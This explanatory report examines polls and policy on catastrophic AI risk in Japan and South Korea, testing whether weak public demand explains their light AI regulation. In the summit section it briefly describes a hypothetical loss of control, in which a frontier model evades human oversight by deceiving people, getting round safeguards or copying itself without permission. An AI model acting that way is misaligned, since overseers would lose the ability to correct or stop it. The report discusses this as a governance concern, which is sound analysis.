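# Public opinion and news coverage of catastrophic AI risk in Japan and South Korea

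## The promises made abroad and the claim about weak public demand

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. People could cause such harm on purpose, for example by using AI to help make a biological weapon. It could also result from loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Discussion of both dangers centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

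Japan and South Korea signed international statements on catastrophic AI risk in 2023 and 2024. The statements have had little political support at home. Both countries now have AI laws, but those laws are meant in large part to promote the industry. A common explanation is that voters in neither country asked for anything stronger.

### What the two governments signed

The first text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), came out of the summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including Japan and South Korea, and the European Union backed it. They identified "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, arising from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious,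 even catastrophic, harm". Their promises were milder. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop policies suited to its own circumstances and legal system. They also agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. Ten countries, again including Japan and South Korea, and the European Union joined AI companies in a separate statement on testing models for safety, which the British government published as *Safety Testing* (2023).

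South Korea co-chaired the next summit with the United Kingdom, in Seoul in May 2024. On 21 May the leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). They called safety, innovation and inclusivity related goals and supported the creation of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks. In an annex they said they intended to share information about models, develop tests together and build an international network. Both governments did act on the institutes. Japan had already opened its own in February 2024, and South Korea pledged to found one, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

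Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union went further the next day, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Their main addition was the idea of a threshold, fixed in advance, beyond which a frontier model would pose severe risks unless safeguards were in place. They gave two examples of what might take a model past such a threshold. One was the ability to give meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons. The other was a form of loss of control, in which a model has the ability or tendency to "evade human oversight" by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The British government, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The ministers had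 agreed only to work on proposals for thresholds, and hoped to have some ready before the following summit in France.

Companies made the firmest promise at Seoul. Sixteen of them accepted the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model. None of the sixteen companies was Japanese, but two were South Korean: Naver, which runs the country's leading search engine, and Samsung Electronics.

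None of these texts contains the word "extinction" or requires a government to pass a law. A country could therefore meet their literal terms with a testing institute and some diplomacy. Legislators needed domestic support for the next step, which was to adopt the language about severe risk and attach duties to it.

### The claim about weak demand

This section tests the claim that legislators did not take that step because the public gave them no reason to. Tagui Ichikawa makes this case for Japan in *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Ichikawa counted the sentences about governance in national AI strategies and found that they made up 2.5% of Japan's 2022 strategy, compared with 24% of Britain's 2021 strategy and 65% of a 2020 European Union white paper. Ichikawa argues that Japanese officials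 knew the international debate well, but the public "was just not as interested". Ichikawa also links Japan's preference for non-binding guidelines to the absence of a Western anxiety about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. Ichikawa attributes that absence to culture, since Shinto and Buddhism draw no sharp line between living things and made things, and Japanese popular culture tends to cast robots as friends.

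The argument is coherent, but the evidence for its central premise is weak. The sentence counts measure what officials wrote, and they wrote all of these documents before the public had much experience of ChatGPT. Ichikawa cites no poll for the contrast between Western and Japanese attitudes to AGI, and gives the source as "author's analysis". The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* uses international surveys to describe the Japanese as more pessimistic about AI than people elsewhere in Asia. Both accounts could be partly right, since Ichikawa compares Japan with the West and pessimism about AI in general differs from fear of extinction, but there is too little evidence to assume that the Japanese public is calm.

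Applying the claim to South Korea requires a further assumption. Ichikawa suggests that Japanese perceptions "might" resemble those in China, India and other Asian countries, but does not name South Korea among them. Tech Policy Press' *South Korea May Regret Being First With New AI Law* suggests that local politicians caught an "AI safety bug" from hosting the 2024 summit and felt they had to act quickly. On that account, the law owed more to politicians' ambition than to pressure from voters.

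Ichikawa's own paper also gives several rival explanations for Japan: strict rules laid down in advance are hard to enact in the Japanese legal system, industrial policy has long prioritized innovation, and few officials outside two ministries know much about AI. A volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, likewise pointed to a lack of knowledge. In *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, written after about two months of work with people at Japan's safety institute and Cabinet Office, the volunteer said that the biggest hurdle in Asia's middle powers had until recently been a lack of shared technical context. If this one person's impression is right, stronger public demand might have made little difference.

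### From worry to law

Several things must happen for public demand to turn worry about AI into law. People must be privately worried, and they must give that worry some priority over their other concerns. Newspapers and broadcasters must cover the subject, since coverage keeps it in people's minds and is one way politicians learn what voters care about. Then voters, parties, campaigns or organised groups must put enough pressure on politicians that doing nothing hurts them politically. Finally, the politicians must pass a law despite resistance from ministries and companies that would rather not have one. This order is a simplification, because heavy coverage often comes first and leads people to give the issue priority.

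The chain can break at any of these points, and the break between private worry and priority is the easiest to overlook. Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks them about a named risk. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, for instance, asked people in nine countries, including Japan and South Korea, whether they were worried about humans losing control of AI. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks against others. Pollsters can measure it better with an open question that people answer in their own words.

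Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people in an imaginary country. She first asks, "What worries you most about AI?" Thirty people name loss of control. The rest mention fraud, their jobs or their children's schoolwork, or can't think of anything. Later she asks, "How worried are you that people could lose control of AI?", and 700 say they are very or fairly worried. These answers are consistent, because at least 670 people are worried about loss of control but named another worry, or none, in answer to the first question. One newspaper could report that seven in ten people fear losing control of AI, and another that hardly anyone does, both citing real figures from the same poll.

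Each kind of question has its own bias. A prompted question brings up a risk that people may not have had in mind, and they can easily say they are worried about it. An open question misses everyone for whom the risk comes a close second. Many surveys compromise by asking people to choose their main worries from a list. This shows how the listed risks rank against each other, but not whether anyone would have thought of them unaided. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results in this field depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions. They also stress that what people think about a subject differs from what they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. In a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, they found that the vast majority asked about thoughts and beliefs. Most of the published evidence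 is therefore of the kind that is least informative about public demand. It also comes mainly from North America and Europe.

Evidence from those regions shows that the gap in the invented example can occur. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet when researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues say this is because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Their paper is partly a guide for campaigners, and they recommend talking about jobs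 and children instead, so readers may want to discount the explanation somewhat. The ranking itself is consistent with earlier surveys.

People can also worry a great deal about a danger without putting any pressure on their government. The best-documented case is nuclear war. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, most of them surveys of American adults. When interviewers raised the subject, people reported fear and expected to die if war came, and 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. But most of the time they did not think about it, and they wrote no letters, signed no petitions and joined no organisations. Fiske found no evidence that they expected their own actions to make a difference. The case is a useful comparison for AI, but it also shows that governments can act when most of the public is inactive.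 In those same decades, Washington and Moscow concluded a test ban treaty and began talks on limiting strategic arms.

Public pressure can fail to shape the law. In South Korea, AI Civil Action, a coalition of environmental, women's and digital rights groups, has campaigned on the country's AI Basic Act. The coalition's account, given in an interview for the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026), is that the science ministry shut civil society out of the drafting and produced a law that heavily favours industry. The coalition is a party to the dispute, and its complaints concern human rights and safety in general more than extinction, but its campaign shows that there was some organised demand.

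Governments can also act without public demand. Trippenbach and colleagues note from earlier political research that elites and institutions largely determine the outcome when an issue has low salience. Weak demand gives these decision-makers one less reason to regulate, but they may still do so for reasons of their own, so it cannot be the whole explanation for missing rules.

### Three predictions

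If weak demand is what held the promises back, some things should be true that need not be true otherwise.

If the claim is right, concern about catastrophic AI risk, or at least its salience, should be lower in Japan and South Korea than in places that acted. If only salience is lower, the claim survives in a narrower form, with the break at the second step. If both are as high as elsewhere, the evidence counts against it. The comparison needs care because low salience is common. The European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, and a year later AI ranked low among public problems in a survey that covered three member states, France, Germany and Poland. The survey cannot show what people thought while legislators were writing the law, but it does make it harder to argue that a country needs strong public demand before it can regulate AI.

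If weak public demand explains inaction on catastrophic AI risk, politicians should also act on AI issues where demand is strong. Deepfakes (realistic images, videos or voices of people made or altered with AI) are the obvious test, because they have identifiable victims and worry people in daily life. If politicians acted quickly on deepfakes but slowly on frontier AI, that would suggest they respond when the public insists. This evidence would not be conclusive, because a law against deepfakes is also easier to write and threatens fewer commercial interests. But if politicians also ignored strong demand on other AI issues, weak demand would be a poor explanation for their inaction on catastrophic risk.

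The last prediction, that policy should change when public demand changes, can be tested in Japan. In February 2024 a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* describes how, a year later, an expert committee under the Cabinet Office was markedly more cautious about regulation and preferred to rely on existing laws for each sector. Ichikawa attributes the party's proposal more to developments in Europe and the United States, and to a wish to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws, than to any need to reduce risks in Japan. If Japanese opinion barely changed over those twelve months, public demand doesn't explain either the move towards regulation or the move away from it.

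## Hope and worry about AI in general

In the largest international surveys, pollsters ask how people feel about AI as a whole without naming any danger. South Koreans are usually enthusiastic, while the Japanese seem gloomy in some surveys and unconcerned in others. The results are a rough first test of the claim that people in the two countries worry less about AI than people in places that have regulated it.

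### The balance between concern and excitement

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, using telephone interviews in Japan and South Korea. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) combines the results with those from a separate American survey. Respondents first heard a short description of AI that gave recognising speech or pictures as its examples. Interviewers then asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

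Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in the 25 countries surveyed. Another 22% were more excited than concerned, and 61% felt both equally. In Japan, 28% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 55% felt both equally. The median share of people who were more concerned was 34% across all the countries. South Korea and Israel were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. All nine European Union countries surveyed had a larger share of mainly concerned people than Japan or South Korea, although Germany, at 29%, was only one point above Japan.

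This ranking fits the claim about weak demand, but it depends on how the middle answer is counted. More people in South Korea and Japan than anywhere else said they were equally concerned and excited, and these people are still concerned. Together with those who were mainly concerned, they made up 77% of people in South Korea and 83% in Japan, compared with 76% in Sweden, 82% in Germany and 88% in the United States. By this measure, South Korea is a little below the middle of the 25 countries and Japan a little above it.

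In Japan, 38% of adults aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of those aged 35 to 49 and 14% of those under 35. Poushter and colleagues report no significant age gap in South Korea. Japanese adults under 50 are about as likely to be mainly concerned as South Koreans in general, so most of the difference between the two countries comes from older Japanese. Japanese adults aged 50 and over are slightly more likely to be mainly concerned than people of the same age in Germany (35%) or Sweden (36%), so any unusual calm about AI in Japan is limited to people under 50.

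People in Japan were also more likely to have heard or read a lot about AI (53%, the highest share in the survey) than people in South Korea (21%). Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This doesn't show that hearing about AI makes people excited, because people who like a technology tend to read about it, and young South Koreans are far more likely than old ones to have heard a lot.

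### Excitement and nervousness since 2021

Ipsos, a market research company, measures hope and worry about AI separately. Its respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", so the same person can be both excited and nervous. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) surveyed 19,504 people aged 16 to 74 online in 28 countries in November and December 2021. Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) surveyed 22,816 adults under 75 in 31 countries between 26 May and 9 June 2023, online everywhere except India. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

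| Share who agree | Japan 2021 | Japan 2023 | South Korea 2021 | South Korea 2023 | Average of 31 countries, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous | 20% | 23% | 32% | 44% | 52% |
| AI products make me excited | not asked | 51% | not asked | 76% | 54% |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | 42% | 52% | 62% | 66% | 54% |
| They have profoundly changed my daily life | 30% | 36% | 62% | 73% | 49% |
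| They will do so in the next 3–5 years | 53% | 65% | 76% | 82% | 66% |
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 41% | 43% | 72% | 76% | 67% |

The Japanese public was the least nervous in both surveys. After ChatGPT appeared, nervousness rose by 12 points in South Korea, about as much as the international average, but by only three points in Japan.

South Korean excitement has barely moved since, standing at 74% in the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, according to Ipsos' *AI in Asia* (2026). In Japan, 47% were excited and 31% nervous in 2026. Nervousness in Japan is still low by international standards, but it has grown by about half since 2021, and excitement has slipped a little since 2023. Countries with similar levels of nervousness can differ widely in excitement. In India 79% were excited and 63% nervous, whereas in Australia 36% were excited and 67% nervous.

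South Koreans' enthusiasm for AI does not extend to its effect on jobs. In the 2026 survey, only 14% thought AI would improve the job market, while 55% thought it would make the market worse. This pessimism predates ChatGPT. In a 2021 Ipsos survey, 19% of South Koreans said AI would make employment better for them and their families, the joint lowest share among 28 countries.

In a 2024 survey by South Korea's science ministry, 57% of respondents said that the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. Ipsos had found 66% a year earlier, but it asked about drawbacks rather than risks, so the two figures don't establish a decline. The ministry's result is now two years old. The 2026 figure for excitement suggests that the favourable mood has lasted, though people can be excited about AI without thinking its benefits outweigh its risks.

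### Why Japan looks both gloomy and calm

Japan's reputation for pessimism about AI comes mainly from survey questions about expected benefits. In a 2021 Ipsos survey, 42% of Japanese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, ten points below the international average. They were much more pessimistic about money and work than about the technology. Only 13% expected AI to improve their income, the lowest share of any country surveyed, but 78% expected it to improve their homes and 72% expected it to improve transport, both close to the average.

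Japanese respondents also expected AI to change very little. Ipsos listed 13 areas of life and asked which ones AI would change most. Japanese respondents picked two on average, fewer than people in any other country surveyed, and 29% picked none. Expecting so little change would explain why they were neither very hopeful nor very nervous about AI.

This explanation fitted less well by 2023, when 65% of Japanese respondents expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly and 52% saw more benefits than drawbacks. Both figures were close to the international average, though nervousness was still less than half the average. The 52% was well below South Korea's 66% and Indonesia's 78%, but above Britain's 46% and the United States' 37%. On these figures, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's gloomy account fits a comparison with the rest of Asia, and Ichikawa's calmer one fits a comparison with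 the West.

Low use of AI is a common explanation for Japanese attitudes. In 2023 only 36% of Japanese respondents said AI products had already profoundly changed their daily lives, half the South Korean share. That may help explain why fewer of them were excited, but it can't explain why so few were nervous. In Britain and the United States only 34% reported such a change, yet 65% of British and 63% of American respondents were nervous.

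Low familiarity is another common explanation, but the evidence for it depends on how familiarity is measured. People in Japan were the most likely of any country's respondents to tell Pew they had heard a lot about AI, but the least likely in the 2023 Ipsos survey to say they had a good understanding of it. People can hear about AI constantly and still feel that they don't understand it, and modesty may also lower the Ipsos figure. This lack of confidence isn't unique to Japan. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of respondents worldwide did not feel they understood AI, and that people in advanced economies reported less AI training and literacy than people in emerging ones. Low familiarity also doesn't go with low concern within Japan, where older people have heard less about AI than younger people but are more concerned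 about it.

Japan's low nervousness about AI gives some support to Ichikawa's explanation that religion and popular fiction have made the Japanese comfortable with thinking machines. But this comfort is weakest among people over 50, which would be odd if it came from old religious traditions. Trust in companies does not explain the low nervousness either. In 2023 only 32% of Japanese respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Ipsos found the same share in France and the United States, the lowest of the 31 countries, yet Americans were almost three times as likely as the Japanese to say that AI made them nervous.

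None of these explanations accounts for the whole pattern. Low expectations of change explain the 2021 results best, and low use probably explains part of the gap in excitement between Japan and South Korea. It is still unclear why the Japanese remained much less nervous than others once they expected large changes. The Japanese word used for "nervous" may be stronger than the English one.

### Middle answers

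Some of the difference between countries may come from response style, a tendency to prefer certain kinds of answer whatever the question. Psychologists have long reported that Japanese respondents choose the midpoint of a rating scale more often than Americans do, and the extremes less often. They have found similar habits in other East Asian countries, though less consistently. If these habits were strong enough, the large middle groups in Japan and South Korea would be weak evidence of what people there think about AI.

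In the 2021 Ipsos survey, Japanese respondents were less likely than average to agree with each of the eight statements about AI, both favourable and unfavourable. Their low nervousness may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to agree. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the same reluctance should also have reduced agreement with the statement about excitement. In 2023, more than twice as many Japanese respondents agreed that AI products made them excited as agreed that they made them nervous.

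Other answers in the Pew survey suggest that Japanese respondents do express strong opinions when they have them. For example, 39% said they had "no trust at all" in China to regulate AI, the most negative answer available, while only 5% said this about the United States. Their middle answers about AI in daily life may therefore reflect mixed opinions as much as a habit of choosing the middle option. Germans gave the middle answer almost as often (53%), which an East Asian response style can't explain.

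Leaving out the middle answers allows a rough comparison of the people who chose a side. In Japan, about 1.75 people were mainly concerned for each one who was mainly excited, almost the same ratio as in Germany. In South Korea, the excited still outnumbered the concerned. This comparison assumes that people in the middle would divide the same way if pressed, which they might not. Still, it suggests that South Korea's tilt towards excitement is real, but that its level of concern was the lowest in good part because so many people chose the middle answer. Gaps of a few points between countries mean little. Changes over time and differences between age groups within one country are safer evidence, since a national response style should affect them less.

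The Ipsos figures probably understate how nervous the whole Japanese population is. Ipsos surveys people online and leaves out those aged 75 and over, yet concern in Japan is concentrated among older people. Poushter and colleagues also found that, in many countries, people who are online almost constantly are less likely than others to be mainly concerned.

### Why these questions cannot measure fear of catastrophe

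These surveys asked about ordinary technology. Pew asked about AI in "daily life", and Ipsos asked about "products and services" after defining AI as computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence. Someone who enjoys using an AI translator at work could truthfully say that AI in daily life excites her, even if she suspects that companies will one day build systems nobody can switch off. Her answer would look the same as that of someone who has never thought about such systems. A nervous answer is just as ambiguous, since it may come from someone who fears extinction or from someone who has just received a scam call imitating a relative's voice.

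Another limit of Pew's question is that it measures the balance between two feelings, not the strength of either. Someone who is mildly interested and mildly uneasy would give the middle answer, as would someone who expects AI both to cure cancer and to threaten human survival. The 61% of South Koreans who gave that answer could include many people of either kind.

If 74% of the South Korean public is excited about AI and 55% expects it to damage the job market, then at least 29% must hold both views. Since excitement doesn't rule out an immediate fear about work, there is no reason to think it rules out fear of a remote catastrophe. Low general concern in South Korea, or low nervousness in Japan, therefore doesn't show that the public is unworried about losing control of AI. Pollsters have to ask about that danger specifically, as they did in the nine-country survey of 2023 and in a 2026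 poll for the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun.

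## Worry about losing control of AI and about human extinction

Pollsters have rarely asked people in Japan or South Korea directly about catastrophic AI risk. The best evidence comes from a nine-country survey that the polling company Deltapoll ran in October 2023 and a postal poll of Japanese voters whose results the Asahi Shimbun announced in April 2026. Both suggest more concern than the questions about AI in daily life do.

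### The nine-country survey of 2023

The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned the Deltapoll survey before the Bletchley summit. Between 9 and 13 October 2023, Deltapoll surveyed online 1,137 adults in Japan and 1,142 in South Korea, along with similar numbers in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It weighted each sample to match the country's adult population.

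Respondents said whether they worried about three dangers: people using AI to carry out cyberattacks or help design biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI. In nearly all the countries, more than half were worried about them. The Centre's summary doesn't list the exceptions, so it doesn't show whether most people in Japan or South Korea were worried about each danger. Worry could still be common in an exception, since a country where 49% of people were worried would count as one.

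Deltapoll also asked people how far they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement was highest in South Korea, at 56%, and lowest in Germany, at 40%, with Japan somewhere in between. No more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least 31% of South Koreans and 47% of Germans took neither side.

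These results are evidence against the prediction that people in Japan and South Korea worry less about catastrophic risk than people in places that have regulated AI. Three of the nine countries, France, Germany and Italy, belong to the European Union, which adopted its AI Act the following year. South Koreans were more likely to support the statement than people in any of these three countries, and the Japanese were at least as likely to support it as the Germans.

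In Japan, as in Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States, the largest group of respondents thought AI in general had more risks than benefits. In South Korea, Italy and Singapore, the largest group thought it had more benefits than risks. The Japanese result is surprising because four months earlier, 52% of Japanese respondents had told Ipsos that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. People can find AI products useful and still think that AI in general will do more harm than good. It is also easier to agree with a favourable statement than to choose it over an unfavourable one.

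### How precise the 56% is

Assuming a random sample, the South Korean figure has a margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 1,142) = 0.029). If Deltapoll had repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the results would have fallen within that distance of the true share. The 16-point gap between South Korea and Germany is well outside the margin for a difference between two countries, which is around four points here. South Korea's first place is less certain, since a country with a true figure a point or two higher could have come second by chance.

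The formula assumes that everyone in the country had the same chance of taking part, which is rarely true of online surveys. Pollsters usually find online respondents through panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. If a panel has too few old people, pollsters can count each one more heavily, but this doesn't correct for the fact that a 75-year-old who joins an online panel is probably more comfortable with technology than other people her age. As in the Ipsos surveys, this bias probably makes the Japanese public look calmer about AI than it is.

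Other errors push the figures up. Some people on paid panels answer as fast as they can and may choose "agree" without reading the statement. If one in ten of the South Korean respondents had done this, agreement among the rest would have been 51%. Nobody knows how many did, and a larger sample would not remove the error.

### What agreement with the extinction statement means

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Pollsters adopted the statement because it was short and already famous, but it wasn't written for a survey and is a poor measure of how worried people are.

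Respondents can agree with the statement without accepting slower economic growth, higher prices or a less capable phone. They don't have to choose between AI and other problems either, because the statement places extinction "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so they can think all of them deserve priority. They can also agree without believing that extinction is likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might agree for the same reason that she insures her house against fire, without worrying about either.

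People can also disagree with the statement while taking the danger seriously. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023), a study by the American research group Rethink Priorities, found that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other priorities were more important. Of those who disagreed, 36% mentioned this, and many of them named climate change. They objected to the priority the statement gave to AI risk, and some may well have thought the risk was real.

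Agreement shows that people find extinction from AI reasonable enough to include in a list of serious dangers. The low level of disagreement may be more informative than the 56% who agreed. Where at most 13% of the public objects to treating extinction as a priority, a government would risk little by working on the problem, but the survey can't show that ignoring it would lose a government votes.

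Other pollsters have used the same statement, and their results vary widely. The first was probably Rethink Priorities (2023), which surveyed American adults online on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of the statement's publication. Public First's *ai safety* gives results for Britain from before the Bletchley summit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares several American results with its own survey of people who attended a talk at Harvard University.

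| Who answered | When | Agree | Disagree | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean adults | October 2023 | 56% | 13% at most | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| German adults | October 2023 | 40% | 13% at most | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation |
| British public | 2023 | 48% | 12% | Public First |
| American adults | June 2023 | 59% | 26% | Moss and Sleegers |
| American voters | July 2023 | 70% | not given | Kestin and Soares |
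| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | about 40% | not given | Kestin and Soares |
| Audience at the Harvard talk, beforehand | March 2026 | 93% | not given | Kestin and Soares |

The American results are the most useful for judging the South Korean one. South Korea had the highest agreement in Deltapoll's survey, at 56%, so American agreement in that survey can't have been higher. Yet other pollsters found 59% and 70% agreement in the United States that year. One likely reason is that the polls offered different ranges of answers. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 85% of people took a side, while in Deltapoll's survey no more than 69% can have done so in any country. A pollster who makes the neutral answer less visible or less attractive will find more agreement and more disagreement. South Korea's 56% can therefore reasonably be compared with Germany's 40%, which comes from the same questionnaire,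 but not with another pollster's figure for the United States.

Opinions on the subject may also be easy to change. At the Harvard event, Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke and took questions for about an hour. Of the fifteen people in the audience who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards and none gave a lower one. The group was tiny and had chosen to attend, and Soares is also an author of the study. Still, many people in a national survey may well be forming an opinion as they read the question.

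### Why South Koreans can seem both relaxed and alarmed

In Pew's 2025 survey, South Korea had the smallest share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI, at 16%. In Deltapoll's survey, it had the largest share who wanted extinction risk from AI to be a global priority. The surveys were more than a year apart, but that can't fully explain the contrast, because Deltapoll found a similar one within its own survey. South Koreans leaned towards seeing more benefits than risks in AI, while Germans leaned the other way, yet South Koreans were 16 points more likely to want extinction risk to be a global priority.

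Differences between the questions explain most of the contradiction. Pew asked respondents to weigh two feelings about the AI they encounter in daily life, while Deltapoll asked what the world should treat as important. Someone who regularly uses AI and enjoys it can still want strict safeguards, and may want them more than someone who never uses it.

The numbers are also compatible. In Pew's survey, 77% of South Koreans were at least as concerned as excited about AI. If 73% of them agreed with the extinction statement and everyone who was mainly excited rejected it, overall agreement would still be 56%.

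None of this explains why South Korea ranked above other countries. One possibility is that South Koreans expect more of AI. In the 2023 Ipsos survey, they were much more likely than average to say that AI products had already changed their daily lives. People who think a technology is powerful have reason to expect both large benefits and large dangers from it. An Ipsos survey in 34 countries offers some support for this explanation. The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) reports that 27% of people thought a rogue AI program could cause problems around the world that year, and that concern was much higher in India, Indonesia and China. India and Indonesia are also among the countries where people are most enthusiastic about AI products. But comparisons between countries can mislead, so a better test would be whether the South Koreans who expect the most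 from AI are also the most likely to support the statement.

South Koreans might also agree with statements more readily than other people. This is probably not the main reason, since agreement on Deltapoll's questions about safety testing was highest in Britain, Singapore and Italy. The mention of nuclear war may have had more force in South Korea, which has a nuclear-armed neighbour. Checking this guess would take a survey that tests the statement with and without the mention of nuclear war.

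South Korea's first place on the statement and last place in Pew's ranking together show that its public likes AI and is also willing to see governments guard against the worst outcomes. The first result doesn't make South Korea the country most afraid of AI, because the statement doesn't measure fear, and the second doesn't make it the least afraid of catastrophe.

### The 2026 postal poll in Japan

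Newer and more direct evidence for Japan comes from a postal survey by the Asahi Shimbun, which sent questionnaires to 3,000 randomly chosen voters nationwide and received 1,827 valid replies. When asked how much of a threat it was that AI might one day surpass human intelligence, 78% of respondents saw a threat and 20% did not, according to UDN's *人工智慧成雙面刃？*, a Chinese-language report from a Taiwanese news site.

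UDN says the question was about the degree of threat, so the 78% probably combines people who saw a serious threat with those who saw some threat. The Japanese wording may also differ in tone from the Chinese translation.

Asahi's method is much better than that of the online surveys because Asahi chose the voters itself instead of relying on volunteers, and people who never go online could reply. The margin of error is about two points. The main weakness is that 39% of the people Asahi wrote to did not send back a usable answer, and they may have cared less about AI than those who did. If only half of them saw a threat, the figure for the whole sample would fall to 67%, and it would fall below 50% only if almost none of them did.

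People's general attitude to AI made little difference to this answer. 48% of respondents were optimistic about a future with AI and 41% were pessimistic. Among the optimists, 73% saw a threat in AI surpassing human intelligence, which implies that about 83% of the other respondents did too. 65% of all respondents thought AI would make people happier, so at least 43% both held that view and saw a threat.

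The age pattern resembles the one Pew found. Among people aged 70 and over, 51% were pessimistic, while 62% of those in their forties were optimistic. Women were less optimistic than men (41% against 56%). Optimism was most common among people under 50, but nearly three in four optimists saw a threat, so this fear can't be limited to the more pessimistic older generation.

The poll is the strongest evidence so far against Ichikawa's view that Japan lacks the Western anxiety about artificial general intelligence. People with that anxiety worry about AI that surpasses human intelligence, and familiarity with friendly robots in fiction doesn't seem to have reassured most Japanese voters about it. Ichikawa could reply that opinion changed after the paper came out in 2025, or that anxiety that appears only when a pollster mentions the subject doesn't shape policy. The poll can't settle either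 point, because Asahi did not ask voters an open question.

Another reason for caution is that the question did not specify what AI would threaten. Some respondents may have thought of human survival, and others of their jobs, their children's education or the idea that humans are special. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, 47% thought that using AI would weaken people's ability to think, and 65% would not regard AI creations as works of art. Someone with worries like these could easily call superhuman AI a threat without imagining that it might kill anyone.

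People may also call something a threat while doubting that it will ever happen. In Public First's British poll, 65% thought that an AI much smarter than humans was possible, and the rest doubted it or had no view. If Japanese voters are similarly divided, some of the 78% were describing a danger without being convinced that it was possible.

### What pollsters in the two countries have asked since

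Pollsters in Japan and South Korea kept asking about AI during 2026, but about more immediate and practical matters. In August, Adnkronos' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026) reported a Jiji Press survey in which 24.9% of people in Japan believed that more advanced AI would replace their friends and families. Dentsu Soken, a Japanese consulting and technology company, surveyed 12,000 people in June. Mynavi News' *AIやロボットに仕事を奪われる不安、就労者の約3割に* (2026) describes the results on fear of losing work to AI and willingness to let AI programs manage money or book holidays.

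*AI 판사 도입 주장을 어떻게 생각해?* (채, 2026) reports that when a South Korean polling company asked people whether they sympathised with calls to introduce AI judges, 58.8% did in telephone interviews with a human interviewer and 64.8% did in automated calls. This support does not necessarily conflict with the public's fear of losing control of AI, even though judges have great power over other people. The answers may reflect dissatisfaction with human judges as much as confidence in machines, and people may have assumed that a human court could overturn an AI judge's decision. The six-point difference between the two methods, on the same question from the same company, is about twice the margin of error for a sample of 1,000, which suggests that the polling method can affect the results.

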